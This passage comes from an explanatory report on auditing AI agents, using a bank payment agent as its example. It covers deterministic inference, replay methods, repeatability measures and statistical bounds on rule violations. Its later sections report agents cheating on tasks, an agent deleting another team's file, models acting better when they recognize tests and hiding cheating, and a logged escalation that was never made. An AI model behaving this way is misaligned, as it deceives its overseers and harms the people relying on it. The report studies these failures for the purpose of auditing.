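He's solution was to rewrite the GPU's low-level routines (kernels) so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. These batch-invariant kernels are slower because the GPU can no longer divide the work in the fastest way for each batch. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models, adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the SGLang version, which appeared the same month as He's post.

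LLM-42 keeps the fast kernels and checks their output:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the ordinary way.
2. It passes them through the model again in a batch of fixed size, which gives a reference answer. This step is quick because the model can process existing tokens in parallel.
3. If the two versions match, the server accepts the tokens and continues.
4. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the reference token at that point, discards the rest and starts again from there.

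A customer can request this check for some requests and leave the others alone.

CoRun, built by Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt by itself and then generates tokens in a batch of constant size, filling empty places with dummy tokens. It also ties the random numbers to each request, so a request's position in the batch cannot affect its sampling. *BlockLock* (2026) likewise fixes the shape of the batch and leaves the kernels unchanged.

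In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) defined determinism for a whole server. Two requests with the same prompt and the same starting point for sampling must get exactly the same scores at every token, however the server batches them, splits up a long prompt or reuses earlier calculations. They then built a server and used software to check a proof that it meets this definition. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work as expected.

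*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service that runs its own deterministic kernels on a fixed type of GPU with fixed software versions. Outside parties can rerun a request and check that the output matches exactly.

The table gives the main speed measurements. Throughput is the number of tokens a server produces per second, and the A100, H100 and H200 are successive Nvidia data-center GPUs.

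| Method and source | Model, hardware and workload | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM, Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen-3-8B on one GPU; 1,000 outputs of about 100 tokens | 42 seconds, against 26 by default; 55 before the lab improved one kernel |
| Batch-invariant kernels in SGLang, Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B on H100; 4,096 requests per workload | 24 to 36 percent less throughput than the default |
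| LLM-42, Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B on H100; 11 requests at once, one of them deterministic | 911 tokens per second, against 931 by default and 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode |
| CoRun, Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3; 300 requests per workload, up to 256 at once | 15 to 324 percent more throughput than batch-invariant vLLM |
| Fixed batch shape, *BlockLock* | Qwen3-8B and 14B; batches of four | 5.4 to 6.9 percent slower than default vLLM; batch-invariant vLLM took more than twice as long as the default |
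| Vosti, Qin and colleagues | Llama and Gemma models on one H200; batches of four | Generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as batch-invariant vLLM, but slower than the default modes |
| EigenAI, Alves and colleagues | H100; batches of eight, 1,024 tokens | 1.8 percent overhead |

These figures cannot be used to rank the methods. He's improved kernels took 62 percent longer than the default and EigenAI reports an overhead of 1.8 percent, but the two tests used different software, workloads and baselines. CoRun's gains were measured against a slow deterministic mode, so they do not show how much speed a firm would lose by switching from the default.

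Results for LLM-42 also conflict. When every request was deterministic, Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one workload, but Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels. The tests by Zhao and colleagues included larger models, and the server discarded 18 percent of the tokens generated by Qwen3-8B and 45 percent of those from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its parts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a small rounding difference may send a token to different parts, which changes the calculation much more than rounding alone.

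The result with one deterministic request in eleven is probably too optimistic for the payment agent. An auditor may select any of the month's 600,000 alerts, and the bank cannot make a run deterministic afterward, so every alert would need the check from the start. The overhead would be closer to that result if other departments shared the server and did not need repeatable outputs. The LLM-42 prototype also cannot reuse its work on earlier parts of a conversation, which is a significant drawback for an agent that sends a longer version of the same prompt in every round.

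CoRun's large batches would not suit the bank either. If a run typically takes eleven seconds, 20,000 alerts a day means an average of two or three runs at once. In a test with only one active request, CoRun became slower than batch-invariant kernels once it padded the batch beyond 64 places. A smaller fixed batch would make more sense, and *BlockLock*'s tests with batches of four are the closest to the bank's workload. The bank could also avoid batching by running several copies of the model, each handling one alert at a time. It would need at least three copies on average and more at busy times, which would be affordable for a small model but expensive for a very large one.

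A bank should also test any product a vendor describes as deterministic. Qin and colleagues compared the scores from vLLM and SGLang in their deterministic modes while varying the batching and other server conditions. With Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's scores matched in all 784 comparisons. With Gemma3-4B, one version of the same mode matched in 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the server split the prompt differently. A mismatch in the scores does not always change the chosen token, but it shows that the mode is not fully deterministic under those conditions.

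Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It runs on a single GPU and does not yet support mixture-of-experts models, so the bank could not use it for many of the largest models. Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that CoRun is deterministic, but their test used 32 prompts per model and at most eight output tokens per prompt, whereas the first difference in the Feynman test appeared at token 103. EigenAI's developers report that its outputs matched in 10,000 runs on H100 chips. They also found that faulty memory could cause differences until they switched on error correction.

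### What identical outputs leave unsolved

Deterministic inference makes outputs repeatable only for one model on one fixed setup, and a vendor can change either without telling the bank. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the vendor may change the systems behind the model instead of the model itself. When Alves and colleagues ran the same requests on A100 and H100 chips, none of the outputs matched exactly. A vendor that moved the bank's requests to newer chips could change some of the agent's decisions without changing the model's name or version.

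Determinism would at least make such changes easier to notice. The bank could send the same fifty test prompts every morning and compare the answers with the previous day's. If the service were deterministic, one different answer would show that something had changed, though not whether the change mattered. Answers from an ordinary service vary anyway, so the bank would need repeated runs to tell whether the agent now broke its rules more often.

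A deterministic agent can also reach different decisions when outside information changes. If the government adds the supplier to the sanctions list at 9:00, an agent that checks the list at noon should reach a different decision from the one made at 2:14. Alves and colleagues acknowledge that EigenAI cannot repeat the work of an agent that calls outside tools unless someone has recorded the tools' responses. The same applies to the agent's memory and any documents it retrieves.

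A third problem is that even a deterministic model may respond differently to small changes in wording, because its output is guaranteed to repeat only if the prompt is exactly the same. Writing "Ltd" instead of "Limited" after the supplier's name changes the prompt and therefore the scores. So does a different time of day, if the software includes the time in the prompt. Such changes usually will not affect the decision, but deterministic inference does not guarantee this.

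This matters to an auditor because no two alerts are quite the same, and even a deterministic agent has no written rule showing which other payments a test result applies to. If the auditor repeated the 2:14 alert a thousand times and got the same answer, that would show that the agent handles that alert consistently, but it would be little evidence of how the agent would handle an alert about the next furniture importer.

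A deterministic system can still be consistently wrong, and Qin and colleagues point out that even a server that always returned zeros would meet their definition. In the sampling example, the agent releases the payment without checking the list in about one run in five at temperature 1. It never does so at temperature zero, because the list check has the higher score. If the scores were reversed, the agent would skip the check every time it received that prompt at temperature zero.

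Determinism can also hide how close an agent is to breaking a rule. If the agent sometimes checks the list and sometimes does not, repeated runs will reveal the problem. Under deterministic inference at temperature zero, every run makes the same choice, even when the top two tokens have almost equal scores. A bank that chooses deterministic inference could still detect these near-ties by recording the scores of the leading tokens, if its model or vendor makes them available.

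## Re-running a past decision

An auditor who wants to re-perform the 2:14 release has to run the agent again in some form. Engineers use the word "replay" for several procedures, so a successful replay may mean that the agent made the same decision again, or only that the bank kept a good recording of the first decision.

### Live rerun, controlled replay and playback

The procedures differ in which parts of the system run again and which parts the software replaces with recorded answers.

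| Procedure | Model | Tools | What a match shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live rerun | Runs again | Run again on today's data | The agent makes the same decision today | What the agent would have done with the original data |
| Controlled replay | Runs again | Return the recorded responses | The agent can reach the same decision from the same information | How often it would decide differently |
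| Playback | Returns the recorded outputs | Return the recorded responses | The record is complete enough to rebuild the run | Whether the model would decide the same way again |

A live rerun is the simplest method, but anything that has changed since the decision can affect the result. If the supplier has since been added to the sanctions list, the auditor can learn little about the 2:14 decision from a different result. The bank must also disconnect the release tool first, or the rerun could send the supplier another $48,000.

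Controlled replay keeps the outside information fixed. The model processes the original alert again, and when it looks up the importer or the sanctions list, it receives the response recorded that night. The time of day and any stored memories must also come from the record. This is the closest equivalent to re-performance, but the bank needs the original model, prompts and settings, which it may be unable to get once a vendor has retired the model. One match is also weak evidence, because an agent that skips the sanctions check one time in five would still pass a single replay four times out of five.

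No model runs during playback. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents a playback tool called agrepl, which sits between the agent and the network and records every exchange with models and other services. It later returns those responses with the network cut off. The tool's page, *agrepl* by Taiwrash, describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution". The tool reproduced the original perfectly in 250 replays across five workloads, which is useful for finding bugs but is not evidence that agents are repeatable.

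Playback can still fail, and a failure can be informative. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which stores each model and tool response under a fingerprint of the request that produced it. In strict mode, ActiveGraph reruns the software around the model and stops at the first event that differs from the log. The difference might come from an edited prompt or from code that reads the clock directly. In the default permissive mode, ActiveGraph sends a changed request to a live model and continues. A completed run may therefore combine recorded responses with new ones, so an auditor should ask which mode produced a result.

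Even a perfect playback shows only that the record is internally consistent. If the log contained a false response from the sanctions list, playback would repeat it. *Proof of Execution* (2026) states the same limit for its own replay method.

An auditor can also use the method in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which plays back a run up to a chosen point and then lets the agent continue live. For the 2:14 alert, the auditor could stop just after the agent found the importer's eleven earlier payments and have the model choose its next step a hundred times. The auditor could then count how often it checks the sanctions list at that point and how often it releases the payment instead. The guarantee covers only the part played back. It requires the same code and configuration, a record of every response that affected the run, and a check that each new request matches the recorded one.

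### Requests with no recorded response

In a controlled replay, the model may make a request that it did not make in the original run. For example, if the agent now looks up the supplier's parent company as well as the supplier, the bank has no recorded response to return for the parent company.

The worst solution is to return an empty result, because the agent may take it to mean that the parent company is not on the list. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), a method for specifying and testing agents, distinguishes a lookup that found nothing from one that failed. If required evidence is missing, the agent must abstain or escalate. Replay software needs the same distinction, so that a gap in the recording is not mistaken for a sanctions check that found no match.

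The strictest solution is to stop the replay when it diverges. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for AI agents, does this by default and writes a record of the divergence. This keeps invented information out of the test, but a bank could lose many replays to trivial differences, such as two lookups in the opposite order. ActiveGraph avoids the ordering problem because it stores tool responses by tool name and arguments instead of by position.

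Matching calls by their arguments fails when a tool's answer depends on earlier actions. A payment-status lookup might return "pending" before the agent places a hold and "held" afterward, even though the request is identical. *TVCACHE* (2026), a system for training agents, therefore compares the whole sequence of calls. If it finds no match, it runs the new call in a saved copy of the environment or repeats the full sequence in a fresh one. A bank could do something similar by keeping dated versions of its customer database and the sanctions list. The replay could then look up the parent company as of 2:14 and get a true answer.

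Some systems have a language model fill the gaps. In *Firefly* (2026), a model returns a stored response if it judges the new request equivalent to a recorded one, writes a new response if the two differ in a minor detail, and otherwise rejects the call with an error. About 79 percent of the responses that reached agents were exact copies of real ones. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) also simulates missing responses, but logs them separately to keep them out of the real record. Simulating responses is reasonable for training or benchmarking an agent, but in an audit, an invented answer about a possibly sanctioned company would test the agent on a situation that never existed.

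If the bank has no dated copy, the auditor should stop the replay, report the result as undetermined and keep the case in the count. Dropping such cases would remove runs in which the agent behaved differently, making the agent look more repeatable than it is.

### How closely two runs match

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, set out a framework for measuring repeatability, the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH). With the refinements in a follow-up study, it compares runs at four levels of detail:

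1. The final decision: both runs release the payment.
2. The tool names, in order: both runs look up the customer, check the sanctions list and call the release tool.
3. The arguments: both runs also search the list for the same company name and registration number.
4. The results: both runs also receive the same entry from the list.

The framework's stricter summary measure is case unanimity. If a test has *n* cases and *k* runs of each:

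Case unanimity = (number of cases in which all *k* runs agree) / *n*

One different run is enough to make a case fail, so the score depends heavily on the number of runs. Suppose the agent releases a particular payment 90 percent of the time and escalates it 10 percent of the time. The probability that *k* independent runs all agree is:

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

For the same agent, this is 73 percent for three runs and about 43 percent for eight. An auditor therefore cannot compare one vendor's score from three runs with another's from eight.

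### What the DFAH experiments found

The usable results in the paper's current version come from two synthetic tasks of 50 cases each. In compliance triage, the agent reviews a transaction alert and decides whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate it. In DataOps, it handles an error in financial data, such as a missing security identifier, by fixing it, escalating it or quarantining the record. Seven models, in 12 combinations of model and task, produced 2,957 executions.

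The table gives case unanimity for the final decision and for the ordered tool names. It does not compare arguments.

| Model | Runs per case | Triage: decision | Triage: tools | DataOps: decision | DataOps: tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 92% | 84% | 74% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 8 | 100% | 100% (no tool calls) | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68% | 66% | 94% | 70% |
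| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68% (44 cases) | 41% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 44% | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72% | 44% | 64% (25 cases) | 20% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the widest gap between consistency of decisions and consistency of tool use, on DataOps. It made the same decision every time in 84 percent of cases, but used the same sequence of tools in only 26 percent. So in at least 29 of the 50 cases, it repeated its decision even though its sequence of tools varied.

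The follow-up study, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), gives an example from Gemini 2.0 Flash. In case DQ-030, the agent decided to escalate in all three runs but called the tool that escalates to a person in only one. In the other two, it looked up reference data and past fixes, in opposite orders, and then stopped. If an agent at a bank did this, the record would show an escalation that no staff member had received.

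Faults in the original logs weaken these results. When the software could not read an agent's answer, it could record a default decision without marking it as one. In the worst case, 16 such substitutions in Gemini 2.0 Flash's 300 runs would erase the average gap between its decision agreement and its path agreement. The logs for the Claude models gave a temperature of zero, but the requests never set one, so some of the variation may come from ordinary sampling. The saved records also do not exactly reproduce the set of runs used in the published tables.

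The comparison favors the models that were run only three times. GPT-OSS 20B scored 86 percent on triage over eight runs and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 82 percent over three, so GPT-OSS 20B's true lead is more than four points. All of these models are also well behind current ones.

Ren and colleagues quote figures from an earlier version of Khatchadourian's paper, which reported more than 4,700 runs on three tasks. The third task, checking trades against portfolio limits, had inconsistent totals and labels, and Khatchadourian no longer treats it as evidence. Both ends of the often-quoted range for frontier models, 50 to 96 percent, came from that task. The range on the other two tasks is 64 to 94 percent. The earlier "accuracy" figures measured agreement with synthetic labels that no independent expert had checked. The current version also withdraws the conclusion that small models trade accuracy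 for repeatability.

### Results on 2026 models

In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of the 100 cases and recorded arguments and results as well as tool names. The scores below are the average share of runs that matched the most common answer. A two-to-one split counts as 67 percent here but as zero in case unanimity, so these figures look higher than those in the previous table.

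| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names and arguments | 51.5% | 45.0% |
| Tool names, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had scored 94.3 percent on decisions and 73.3 percent on tool names on the same measures. The newer model was no more repeatable, although the two tests used different settings. The 2026 figures leave out ten cases with unusable records, and Claude Sonnet 5's DataOps results fell one case short of the planned minimum.

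Adding the results changed nothing because the simulated tools always returned the same result for the same arguments. The tools could also respond to new requests, so missing responses were not a problem in the tests, though they would be for a bank with a real alert.

A log of tool names can miss differences in the evidence behind a decision. In case DQ-003, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated each time. In two of the runs, its search for past fixes found a record of 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. In the third, it used a different search term and found nothing.

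Agents can be much more repeatable when the work has fixed steps. Two local models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, ran each case of a reconciliation task eight times, and every case required the same four lookups. Of the 100 groups of repeated runs, 99 had usable records, and within each of those the decisions and full paths matched exactly. A bank may gain more repeatability by fixing the order of an agent's lookups than by changing its model, though this evidence comes from one simple task.

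Agreement scores are also reliable only when the records are complete. In a separate test, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs, and the agreement scores stayed perfect because every record had the same gap. A check for required tool names caught 24 of the deletions. Comparing each record with a second one, which the software wrote as each call finished, caught all 48.

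### When a different path matters

In 122 cases from the older runs, the agent reached the same decision every time, but its sequence of tool calls varied. Only the order changed in 17 of these cases. In 58, the agent used the same tools a different number of times, and in 47 it used different tools. Most of the 47 involved a tool that performs an action or a control, rather than one that only gathers evidence. Nobody had established which calls each case required, so these figures do not show how many changes would have broken a rule.

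For the payment agent, the same kind of difference can be harmless or serious.

| Difference between runs | Harmless | Breach or error |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Checks the sanctions list before looking up the importer | Checks the list after releasing the payment |
| Repetition | Checks the list twice | Releases the payment twice |
| Arguments | Writes "Ltd" instead of "Limited" and finds the same entry | Compares the wrong registration number |
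| Missing call | Skips the payment history, which the policy does not require | Skips the sanctions list |

The bank should decide which differences matter before it runs the test, as Mandl and colleagues recommend, so that nobody can explain away a bad result afterward. In their example, a coding agent has to add a check on international bank account numbers (IBANs) to payment software. One run passes every test. Another uses an unapproved software library and fails. A third produces different code from the first but passes the same tests, so it counts as equivalent.

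They also point out that two approved versions in their example could treat the same customer differently if the requirement does not say whether to accept an account number in lowercase letters. A bank's list of relevant differences will have gaps like this, so an auditor should also read a sample of the differences left off the list.

Khatchadourian suggests reviewing every case in which the decisions agree but the paths differ, and classifying it as harmless, a possible control failure or unresolved. The procedure is untested and could be expensive. In the July runs, about two-thirds of the cases with unanimous decisions had more than one path. Software would have to filter out the clearly harmless differences before a person looked at the rest.

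### Should auditors require repeatability?

The original argument for requiring reproducibility, in *Replayable Financial Agents*, was that an examiner who replays several past decisions expects all of them to reproduce. If each of ten decisions independently has a 95 percent chance of matching, all ten will match only about 60 percent of the time.

Ren and colleagues give a more practical reason, which is that an auditor may be unable to tell whether a replay differs because of sampling, a new model version or a changed input. They would accept a replay that differs if the auditor can explain why from the records alone. Repeatability also matters for equal treatment. Two loan applicants with identical finances should not get different answers because of a random draw, even if the lender's policy would allow either answer.

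By contrast, Mandl and colleagues hold that an auditor needs to trace how a result came about and why it passed the required checks, and can do this without rerunning the model. If another run would have produced a different but acceptable result, they treat that as a question of robustness, not a failure of control.

The experiments support the view that repeatability is poor evidence of compliance. In one test case, a small model chose to investigate a $20 discrepancy in all three runs, although the rule required it to escalate anything of $10 or more. Khatchadourian also tested two AI checkers that judged whether a proposed banking action was permitted, asking about each of 108 invented situations three times. The more consistent checker gave its most common verdict 98.7 percent of the time but matched the written rules in only 54.5 percent of its answers. The less consistent one, at 93.1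 percent, matched the rules in 82.6 percent.

It is better to judge a past decision by whether it complied with the policy in force at the time. The 2:14 release complied because the agent compared a second identifier before it released the money. If a replay skipped that comparison, the original release would still be compliant, but the skipped step would be a reason to examine other releases.

Repeated runs are still useful for testing the agent if the bank checks whether each run is acceptable. Song defines a set of acceptable outcomes for each task and requires every repeated trial to satisfy the safety rules. Under that approach, the payment agent could pass by releasing the payment after comparing identifiers in one run and escalating it in the next. It would fail if it released the payment without the comparison even once. For decisions such as consumer credit, where similar customers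 should get similar answers, the bank could also limit how often the decision may change between runs.

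## Estimating how often an agent breaks a rule

An agent can pass every repeated trial and still break a rule on the next one. An auditor can ask whether the sanctions filter complies, but for the payment agent it makes more sense to ask how often it breaks a rule and how much testing it takes to estimate that.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the agent breaks the rule on a fraction *p* of alerts, and each test is independent of the others. The chance of *n* tests without a violation is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

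(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than a few dozen tests, this is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations a day at 20,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | About 5,200 |
| 300 | 0.99% | About 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | About 20 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | About 1 |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses the bound to decide when an agent may act without approval. It separately calculates the chance that the next run will fail, which the bound does not give. If all violation rates were equally likely before testing, that chance is 1 in 12 after ten clean runs. The same method gives 1 in 3,002 after 3,000 clean tests, or about seven violations a day for the payment agent.

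Short tests can easily miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts would have a 73 percent chance of giving none on one public test of 313 prompts. The largest of the eight test suites the paper reviewed had 2,100 prompts, still too few to bring that chance below 5 percent.

If a violation does turn up, the bank needs more tests to support the same limit. *CORE-RL* (2026) tests control software trained by trial and error. Its 5 percent limit and 90 percent confidence require 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 132 if three fail. At the bank's 0.1 percent limit and 95 percent confidence, one violation would raise the requirement from about 3,000 tests to about 4,700.

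Testing alone becomes impractical when the permitted failure rate is very low. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that certifying a one-in-a-billion failure rate takes about three billion clean runs, and proposes proving as much of the program correct as possible and sampling only the rest. Suppose ordinary software guaranteed the comparison for 99 percent of the bank's alerts. The agent could then break the rule only on the other 200 a day, and 600 clean tests drawn from that group would lower the bound to one violation a day.

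### Choosing the test cases

The bank could run 3,000 different alerts once each, or 60 alerts fifty times each. The second plan takes less work to prepare but may provide much weaker evidence. If the agent always fails on suppliers with no registration number and never on others, repeating an alert adds no information. The 3,000 runs then provide only as much evidence as 60 tests, and the bound is 4.9 percent, or about 970 violations a day.

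Most agents probably fall between that extreme and complete independence. For *m* alerts with *k* runs each, the effective number of tests is roughly:

*mk* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the results of runs on the same alert. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs provide only about as much information as 500 independent tests. Repeated runs help the bank see how much the agent's results vary on one alert, but the bank needs a range of alerts to estimate the violation rate across its business.

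Combining the failure rates of two agents raises the same problem. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both used the same model, both failed on 90 percent of the tasks where at least one failed. If the payment agent and a second agent checking it each failed once in a thousand alerts, and their failures were independent, both would fail on the same alert once every 50 days. With the overlap in that experiment, this would happen about 19 times a day. The experiment used a small model that failed often, so the overlap for rare failures may differ.

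The alerts should also resemble live ones, so a random sample of recent alerts is a good starting point, but it will contain few unusual cases. Suppose 1 percent of alerts involve a supplier with no second identifier on file, so the agent must escalate them. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 30 such alerts. The bank could instead use stratified sampling, which divides the alerts into groups and sets a sample size for each.

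| Clean tests in each group | Bound for alerts with no identifier (200 a day) | Bound for other alerts (19,800 a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 2,970, in proportion | About 19 violations a day | About 20 violations a day |
| 1,500 and 1,500 | About 0.4 violations a day | About 40 violations a day |

The second plan gives much better evidence about the rare group and weaker evidence about the rest. It makes sense if a violation in the rare group would be more serious.

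The bank must weight the results when it combines the groups. If the second plan found 15 violations, all in the rare group, dividing 15 by 3,000 would give an estimate of 100 violations a day. The correct estimate is 1 percent of the rare group's 200 daily alerts, or two violations a day.

A bank with its own fine-tuned model may be able to measure a rare failure without thousands of extra runs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes failures that typically do not appear in 2,000 runs. Its method reverses the changes that fine-tuning made to the model's token scores until failures become common, measures the failure rate at that point, and uses it to estimate the original rate. The method requires access to those scores and covers one prompt at a time, so the bank would still need to test varied cases.

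### Average success and pass^k

Developers usually report an agent's average success rate, which doesn't show whether its failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in a few. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

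If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimates for that task are as follows, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*:

- pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
- pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Seven successes in eight trials give an average success rate of 87.5 percent, a pass^3 of 62.5 percent and a pass@3 of 100 percent. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works, but not an agent that makes payments, because a correct second attempt does not recover money the agent sent by mistake on the first.

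*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analysis. In one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash made every decision correctly in all three attempts on 31 percent of the tasks, and in at least one attempt on 54 percent. A single run cannot reveal this gap, yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that developers too often base an agent's reported score on one run.

Pass^k can also differ between agents with the same average. Suppose one agent has a 90 percent chance of handling any alert correctly, while another always succeeds on 90 percent of alerts and always fails on the rest. Both average 90 percent, but the first agent's pass^8 score is 43 percent and the second's is 90 percent. The second agent may be easier to control if the bank can identify the alerts that agent gets wrong and send them to staff.

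However, pass^k describes only repeated attempts at the test tasks, and the bank's agent faces 20,000 different alerts a day, so a high pass^k does not bound its violations. If the agent breaks a rule on 0.1 percent of alerts, the chance of a day without a violation is about two in a billion.

### Measured rates depend on the model and the grader

Public tests give some idea of how much models differ. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the latter nearly 80 times Astra's rate. In one case,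 an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was using.

These rates can help a bank choose a model, but they do not predict how often its payment agent will skip a sanctions check. They are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, but these repeats cannot make up for having only 25 scenarios.

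A more capable model will not necessarily cheat less. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend as capability increased. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some.

Estimates of cheating on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, vary widely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that earlier audits found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and in 3.4 percent of successful runs. Kouremetis's own audit found it in 37.1 percent of successful runs where the agent had not been told not to cheat. The audits covered different runs and models, so grading does not explain the whole gap, but a bank should be wary of a low rate if it does not know how the runs were graded.

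A grader's mistakes also change the bound. If the bank's grader catches only 80 percent of violations, the upper bound after 3,000 tests with no reported violations rises from 20 a day to 25. If it wrongly flags one clean run in 200, staff will have about 15 false reports to investigate from the same number of tests. Software can reliably check whether the payment agent made a comparison before releasing the money, because the execution path shows the order of the steps. Checking whether the agent compared the right company requires a test case with a known answer.

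### When an agent recognizes a test

Even with a well-chosen sample, auditors can underestimate how often an agent breaks a rule if it behaves better during tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in 2025 that models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user, when they recognized they were being tested. A payment agent could recognize a test from invented company names, old dates or a release tool that never moves money.

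The bank cannot get a reliable answer by asking the agent. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. An agent may likewise recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

A related problem arises when staff approve every action during a trial and then leave the agent to work alone. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that the trial measures the failure rate under review, but the bank needs the rate without review.

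To look for such differences, the bank can compare test results with a random sample of live alerts that nobody reviewed beforehand. Suppose it finds no violations in 3,000 tests and nine in 3,000 live alerts. If the true rates were equal, the chance of all nine appearing in the live sample would be 1 in 512. The bank should then stop relying on the test result, although a different mix of alerts could also explain the gap. But with live sampling, the bank learns of a violation only after it has happened.

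### Monitoring after launch

A control chart compares a count taken at regular intervals with a limit based on the count's normal variation. Suppose the bank has accepted a violation rate of 0.1 percent and checks 1,000 randomly chosen alerts each day, so it expects to find an average of one violation a day. The usual limit for such counts is the average plus three times its square root. Here the limit is four, so five or more violations in a day trigger an alarm.

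| True violation rate | Violations a day among all alerts | Daily chance of an alarm | Average time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as accepted | 20 | 0.37% | 273 days (a false alarm) |
| 0.2% | 40 | 5.3% | 19 days |
| 0.5% | 100 | 56% | 1.8 days |

The chart detects a fivefold rise quickly, but if the rate only doubles, the agent will commit about 760 violations on average before the alarm. A lower threshold would detect the rise sooner but produce more false alarms. A cumulative-sum chart, which carries each day's excess forward, usually detects a small but lasting rise sooner.

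Repeated checking causes trouble for ordinary statistical tests. If the bank ran a fresh test every day with a 5 percent chance of error, it would have a 64 percent chance of at least one wrong result in 20 days. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore use a test that stays valid however often someone looks at it. It works like a series of bets:

1. The bank starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the agent's violation rate is below 0.1 percent.
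2. Each clean alert raises the stake by about 0.05 percent, and each violation halves it.
3. If the stake reaches $20, the bank accepts that the rate is below the limit.

If the true rate is 0.1 percent or more, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and the chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The bank can therefore check after every alert and stop whenever it likes. With these odds, the bank needs about 6,000 clean alerts, plus about 1,400 more for each violation. The fixed test needs only 3,000 clean alerts, but with this test the bank can still pass after a violation. In the paper's experiments, this kind of test wrongly certified a system at most 4.71 percent of the time.

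A model update returns the stake to $1. Bhardwaj and colleagues state that their certificates do not carry over to a new model version or a different mix of tasks. *ContractBench* (2026) tests whether agents keep data from tools intact and use it before it expires. Successive GPT versions scored 23, 71, 49 and 75 percent, which is a good reason for this restriction. At 1,000 checked alerts a day, the bank would need six clean days to reach $20. With weekly updates, it would have adequate evidence about the current version for only about one day in seven.

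The bank can shorten the gap by testing an update before it goes live. *AgentAssay* (2026) passes a new version only if the lower confidence limit on its success rate is above the required level, so a few lucky runs are not enough. A changed prompt also needs new tests. When Kouremetis added a strict instruction against cheating, the overall rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but the rate rose for four of the 22 models.

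An agent may also change gradually during a long session. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, proposes a contract that separates hard rules, which the agent must never break, from soft rules, which it may break briefly if it recovers. An agent satisfies the contract at levels (*p*, *δ*, *k*) if it meets two conditions, each with probability at least *p*:

- It breaks no hard rule during the session.
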